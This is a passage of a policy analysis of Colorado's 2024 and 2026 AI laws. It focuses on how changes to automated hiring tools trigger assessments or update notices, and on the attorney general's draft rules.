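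This would have required a single yearly assessment for monthly releases, as the industry groups wanted, but without their known-risk test. The public-interest groups would have gained wider assessments, which the bill extended to cover risks to accessibility and possible violations of labor, privacy and consumer-protection laws, in wording close to the coalition's proposal.

The disadvantage was that some changes could have gone unassessed for longer. If an employer completed its annual assessment on August 31 and the vendor released a biased update the next day, the employer would have had a year to assess the update, nine months longer than under the 2024 Act. The bill would also have repealed the Act's general duty of reasonable care, which would otherwise have applied during that year, though ordinary anti-discrimination law would still have applied. The bill handled changes of purpose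 better. An employer that adapted its scheduling tool to rank applicants would have had to assess the tool before using it that way, if the bill's assessment duty covered it.

That duty would not have covered many hiring tools. The bill would have required assessments only for systems that made consequential decisions without "meaningful human involvement". If recruiters seriously considered a tool's scores and had the authority to depart from them, their employer would not have needed an assessment.

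Two versions of the bill also differed on hiring, though both removed the modification trigger in the same way. Until March 2027, one version exempted employers of any size from all the deployer duties if they used a tool only to recruit outside candidates and met certain conditions. After that, it limited the exemption to progressively smaller employers. The other version had a narrower hiring exemption that left the assessment duty in place.

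With the definition gone, the bill defined developers to include anyone who "modifies" an AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, and it set no minimum for the change. Under a literal reading, an employer that fixed a display bug in its own hiring tool would have become a developer. This would have had little effect on most employers, because the bill kept the 2024 Act's exemption, under which businesses that did not supply their systems to outside companies did not have to produce the developer's documentation.

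The bill did not become law. After negotiations broke down, Governor Polis, Attorney General Weiser and four other leading Democrats pressed the legislature for a delay, according to Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). In July 2025, Consumer Reports (2025) published a statement from consumer, labor and civil-rights groups urging legislators to reject a delay. The groups argued that companies would already have had nearly two years to prepare and that a delay would reward technology companies for demanding that the law be gutted. In August, TechFreedom's letter *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025) asked for a pause and cited the task force's finding that some of the Act's definitions needed clarification.

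The legislature took up the issue in a special session that month. On August 25, BSA (2025) opposed a proposed amendment to Senate Bill 4, the session's AI bill. Lawmakers agreed only to delay the start of the 2024 Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. They did not change the definition of a modification, the 90-day deadline or the annual assessment. In October, Polis appointed a new 18-member task force to recommend changes to the law. Route Fifty reported that the task force's meetings were not fully open to the public.

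## The 2026 Act: notice of changes in place of reassessment

After negotiations failed in 2025, Governor Polis convened a working group, which drafted a replacement for the whole 2024 Act. The draft replaced prescriptive governance duties with consumer notices, human review and record keeping (Boudjalis, *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* attributes the change to complaints about costs for small businesses, Polis's own doubts about the 2024 Act, and other states' failure to pass comparable laws. xAI also brought a constitutional challenge in federal court in April 2026. Polis signed the replacement on May 14 (Colorado Department of Law, *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*).

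Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. An ADMT is "covered" if a business uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A tool that scores job applicants for recruiters will therefore normally be covered.

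### A test of use instead of risk

The 2026 Act keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but redefines it to cover only deliberate changes that materially alter an ADMT's "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use". The definition no longer includes the risk of discrimination or the words "new" and "reasonably foreseeable", which caused most of the difficulty in the 2024 Act. A vendor can classify a change by comparing the tool's earlier and current purposes, using its manuals, contracts and sales material, without estimating whom the change might harm. The test resembles the purpose half of the EU definition and the purpose test that BSA proposed in 2024.

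A material change to any one of the five kinds of use is enough. "Configured" use is the hardest to pin down. For example, an employer might change a setting so that its hiring tool stops ranking applicants for recruiters and starts rejecting everyone who scores below 40. Even if the manual and the contract already allowed both uses, the configured use has arguably changed, if altering a setting counts as changing the system. Raising an existing cut-off from 60 to 65 is probably not a modification, because the tool does the same job more strictly.

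The definition has no exception for systems that continue to learn, but it hardly needs one, because learning rarely changes what a system is for. For example, a hiring tool that learns to favor graduates of a few colleges is still a tool for ranking applicants.

### Material updates

Retraining also usually doesn't change how a tool is used. If a vendor retrains its hiring tool on new data and the tool begins to mark down career gaps, many applicants' scores will change, but recruiters will use them as before. The retraining is therefore not an intentional and substantial modification under the 2026 Act. It may still be a "material update", a category the 2024 Act did not have.

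A material update is a new version, patch or other revision of a covered ADMT that the developer "knows or reasonably should know is likely to materially affect" either the system's outputs or performance, in a manner relevant to its intended use, or the developer's stated intended use. The revision can be to the software, model parameters, default settings or documentation.

This standard makes clear that the developer's knowledge counts, which the 2024 Act left open. It also gives a vendor no excuse for failing to compare the old scores with the new ones if a reasonable vendor would have done so. But the vendor has to foresee an effect on outputs, and the definition doesn't mention effects on particular groups of people. Suppose one applicant in five is over 50, and a retrained tool lowers their scores by eight points while raising everyone else's by two. The average score stays the same,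 so a vendor that looked only at the average would see no change. A court might well say that the vendor should have looked further, but the Act doesn't expressly require vendors to compare groups.

The Act excludes "routine maintenance, cosmetic changes, or bug fixes" that do not materially influence the system's relevant outputs or performance, or its stated use. A bug fix that changes who gets an interview can therefore still be a material update. Grammatically, however, the condition could apply to bug fixes alone. A vendor could then exclude quarterly retraining of its model as routine maintenance, however much the scores changed. Applying the condition to all three items makes more sense, because otherwise an exclusion for trivial changes could defeat the main rule.

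### What follows a change

The developer must notify each deployer of material updates and of intentional and substantial modifications "within a reasonable time". The duty is the same for both, so the developer rarely has to decide which of the two it has made. It must also give notice of changes to the system's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation, so a developer that revises its list of known limitations should tell deployers even if the software is unchanged. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or otherwise supplied the system for use in consequential decisions.

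The Act doesn't define a reasonable time. If a vendor releases a retrained hiring tool on September 1, it is unclear whether it could wait until November 30 to notify deployers or must notify them before they start using the new version. The vendor may rely on public release notes if the notes contain the required information and the vendor directly notifies each deployer of the release. An email linking to the notes would probably be enough.

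Developers must keep records, including version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates, for at least three years after creating them. Unless another law requires longer, a developer could discard the changelog for a January 2027 version in January 2030, even if employers were still using that version. Deployers must keep records for three years after each consequential decision, but the Act lists version identifiers and changelogs only as items that those records "may include".

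The deployer owes no impact assessment, whether initial, annual or after a change to the system, because the legislature dropped that requirement, along with the risk management program and the duty of reasonable care. The separate Colorado Privacy Act requires assessments for some automated profiling, but its definition of a consumer excludes job applicants, so it does not replace the dropped assessments for hiring tools.

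An employer must instead tell applicants that it uses a covered ADMT. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the tool's role in the decision and explain how to request more information, including the tool's version number if it has one. A person who applied twice could learn that the employer had moved from version 4 to version 5, but the Act gives applicants no right to know what changed between them. These duties apply to organizations of every size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so small employers that the 2024 Act would have excused from assessments must now give notices and keep records.

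Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and record duties. If the office thinks a business can cure a violation, it must first give the business 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A vendor that forgot to announce an update could often cure the violation by sending the notice late. This right to cure ends on January 1, 2030.

### Who becomes a developer, and who stops being one

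The old phrase matters more for deciding who is a developer. A business becomes one if it intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT "such that it becomes a covered ADMT". The change must alter the system's use, and the modified system must materially influence consequential decisions. A consultant that retrains an employer's hiring tool does not become a developer in this way, because the tool's use is the same and the Act already covered it. Under the 2024 Act, the consultant would have become a developer if the retraining had created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

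The 2026 Act also excludes a business that develops and uses an ADMT for internal purposes and does not make it available to anyone else for consequential decisions. This exclusion will cover most employers that adapt their own tools.

The original developer no longer counts as a developer when an unaffiliated business modifies a covered ADMT in a way that changes its use. This can leave a system with no developer. Suppose a property company buys a hiring tool and adapts it to screen tenants. The vendor is no longer the developer because the use has changed. The property company is not a developer either, because it uses the tool only internally and the tool was already a covered ADMT before the change. If the vendor keeps supplying updates to the underlying model, the Act does not clearly require anyone to warn the company about them. Under EU law, the original provider would usually still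 have to help.

### The four hiring-tool changes under the 2026 Act

| Change | Result under the 2026 Act |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the tool on new data | A material update, if the vendor knows or should know that it is likely to materially affect scores. The vendor must notify employers. |
| The tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices | Not a modification. It is unclear whether gradual drift counts as an update, so the vendor may not owe a notice. |
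| The employer adapts a scheduling tool to rank applicants | A modification that creates a covered ADMT. The employer is a deployer, but not a developer if it keeps the tool in-house. |
| The vendor fixes a display bug | Neither a material update nor a modification. No notice is due. |

The employer doesn't have to assess the changed tool in any of these cases.

### Is notice enough?

The new design is much cheaper to comply with. An employer whose vendor releases a material update every month will receive twelve notices a year, whereas under the 2024 Act it might have had to write four impact assessments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Polis wanted to reduce the burden on small businesses, and start-ups may prefer the risk of an occasional lawsuit to the certain expense of a detailed compliance program.

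Businesses should also find the new test easier to apply. A company can usually show what it sold a tool to do, and it can measure whether scores have changed. Both are easier than predicting whether a change will lead to unlawful discrimination. CTA, the trade association that runs the CES technology show, asked the attorney general for clear definitions and objective compliance standards.

Supporters can also note that anti-discrimination law still applies after every change. The 2026 Act confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws for decisions that a covered ADMT materially influenced. Courts must divide the fault between them, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A vendor with hundreds of customers therefore has good reason to test a retrained model before releasing it. PYMNTS's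 *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its outcomes. But the 2024 Act also left existing anti-discrimination law in place, so the 2026 Act mainly adds the rules on sharing fault.

The legislature gave up any duty to look for new bias after a change. The vendor must tell its customers that scores are likely to shift, but neither the vendor nor the employer has to find out whose scores will fall. The employer can read the notice, install the update and do nothing else. If the new version disadvantages older applicants, the law depends on someone bringing a case, but a rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection, which is rarely enough to show a pattern.

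In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, which work on privacy, consumer protection and children's rights, warned that the Act's wording may create "corporate-friendly loopholes" and that people need information about a decision to pursue a discrimination claim. They asked the attorney general to make deployers describe their procedures for ongoing testing and tell consumers about system changes that affect them. The second request would extend notice of changes to applicants, but it would not require anyone to test the new version.

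Companies may also find the courts less predictable without prescribed controls that show they acted reasonably, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It notes that compliance documents under the 2024 Act would probably have served as evidence in discrimination cases.

The 2024 Act would at least have required employers to write down the new version's foreseeable risks, though this would not have guaranteed that anyone found the bias. A less burdensome safeguard, which the 2026 Act does not include, would be to require the vendor to state in each notice of a material update whether it had compared results for different groups, and what it found.

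### The attorney general's rules

Attorney General Weiser proposed rules on August 11, 2026, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The draft rules on automated decisions do not set a deadline for update notices, specify what the notices must contain, or interpret the definitions of a material update and a modification.

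Update notices fall under the Act's developer section. Any disclosure that section requires must give deployers a "meaningful understanding" of the system's known limitations, its known risks and the circumstances in which they should not use it, so a changelog line such as "improved ranking model" might not be enough.

Developers would also have to describe the types of consequential decisions the system is and is not intended for, which would make later changes of use easier to identify. Under the draft, they "should" explain how to monitor the system, including by collecting and analyzing aggregate data where appropriate. An employer that followed these instructions might notice a new gap between groups after an update, but the draft does not require employers to follow them. A company that builds another developer's covered ADMT into its own product would have to obtain the original documentation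 and pass it to its customers.

A complaint might also lead to a new check of a changed system. In one of the draft's examples, a property company refuses to renew a lease because its tool predicts that the tenant won't pay rent, although the tenant has always paid in full and on time. The tenant asks for human review, and the reviewer concludes that the tool needs checking. Because the tenant could lose housing, the company would find it particularly hard to show that an audit was not commercially reasonable. This process could expose a faulty update, but only after the update had harmed someone who then asked for a review. A rejected job applicant would be less certain to obtain an audit, because the draft presumes review to be reasonable only for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

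The law firm Seyfarth warned that the proposed rules may require significantly more compliance work than the statutes alone suggest. That weakens the cost argument, although most of the extra work involves writing to rejected applicants and reviewing their cases.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* promised a revised draft by September 23. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, gives the revision's date as October 6. The revision would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if a decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about a person and the decision was consistent with it. Companies could rebut this, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.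 The presumption would make it harder for a hiring-tool vendor to argue that its product is not a covered ADMT and so requires no notice of updates. The Chamber objected that a recruiter might agree with the tool for independent reasons.

The revised draft kept the January 1, 2027 start date. In its cover letter, the Department said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses came into compliance. The Chamber found this too vague to plan around and asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules.

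At the public hearing on October 26, a lawyer for EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. Business groups also pressed for changes that day and complained about the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The final rules had not yet been issued.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the xAI litigation was also continuing and enforcement was still suspended. The suit challenged the 2024 Act, but the suspension still had a purpose because the new text replaces the old only from January 1, 2027, six months after the 2024 Act's postponed start date.

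On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date for the 2026 Act. The attorney general must adopt rules on consumer disclosures and consumer rights by January 1. Rules on update notices are optional, so the courts may have to decide what counts as a reasonable time.
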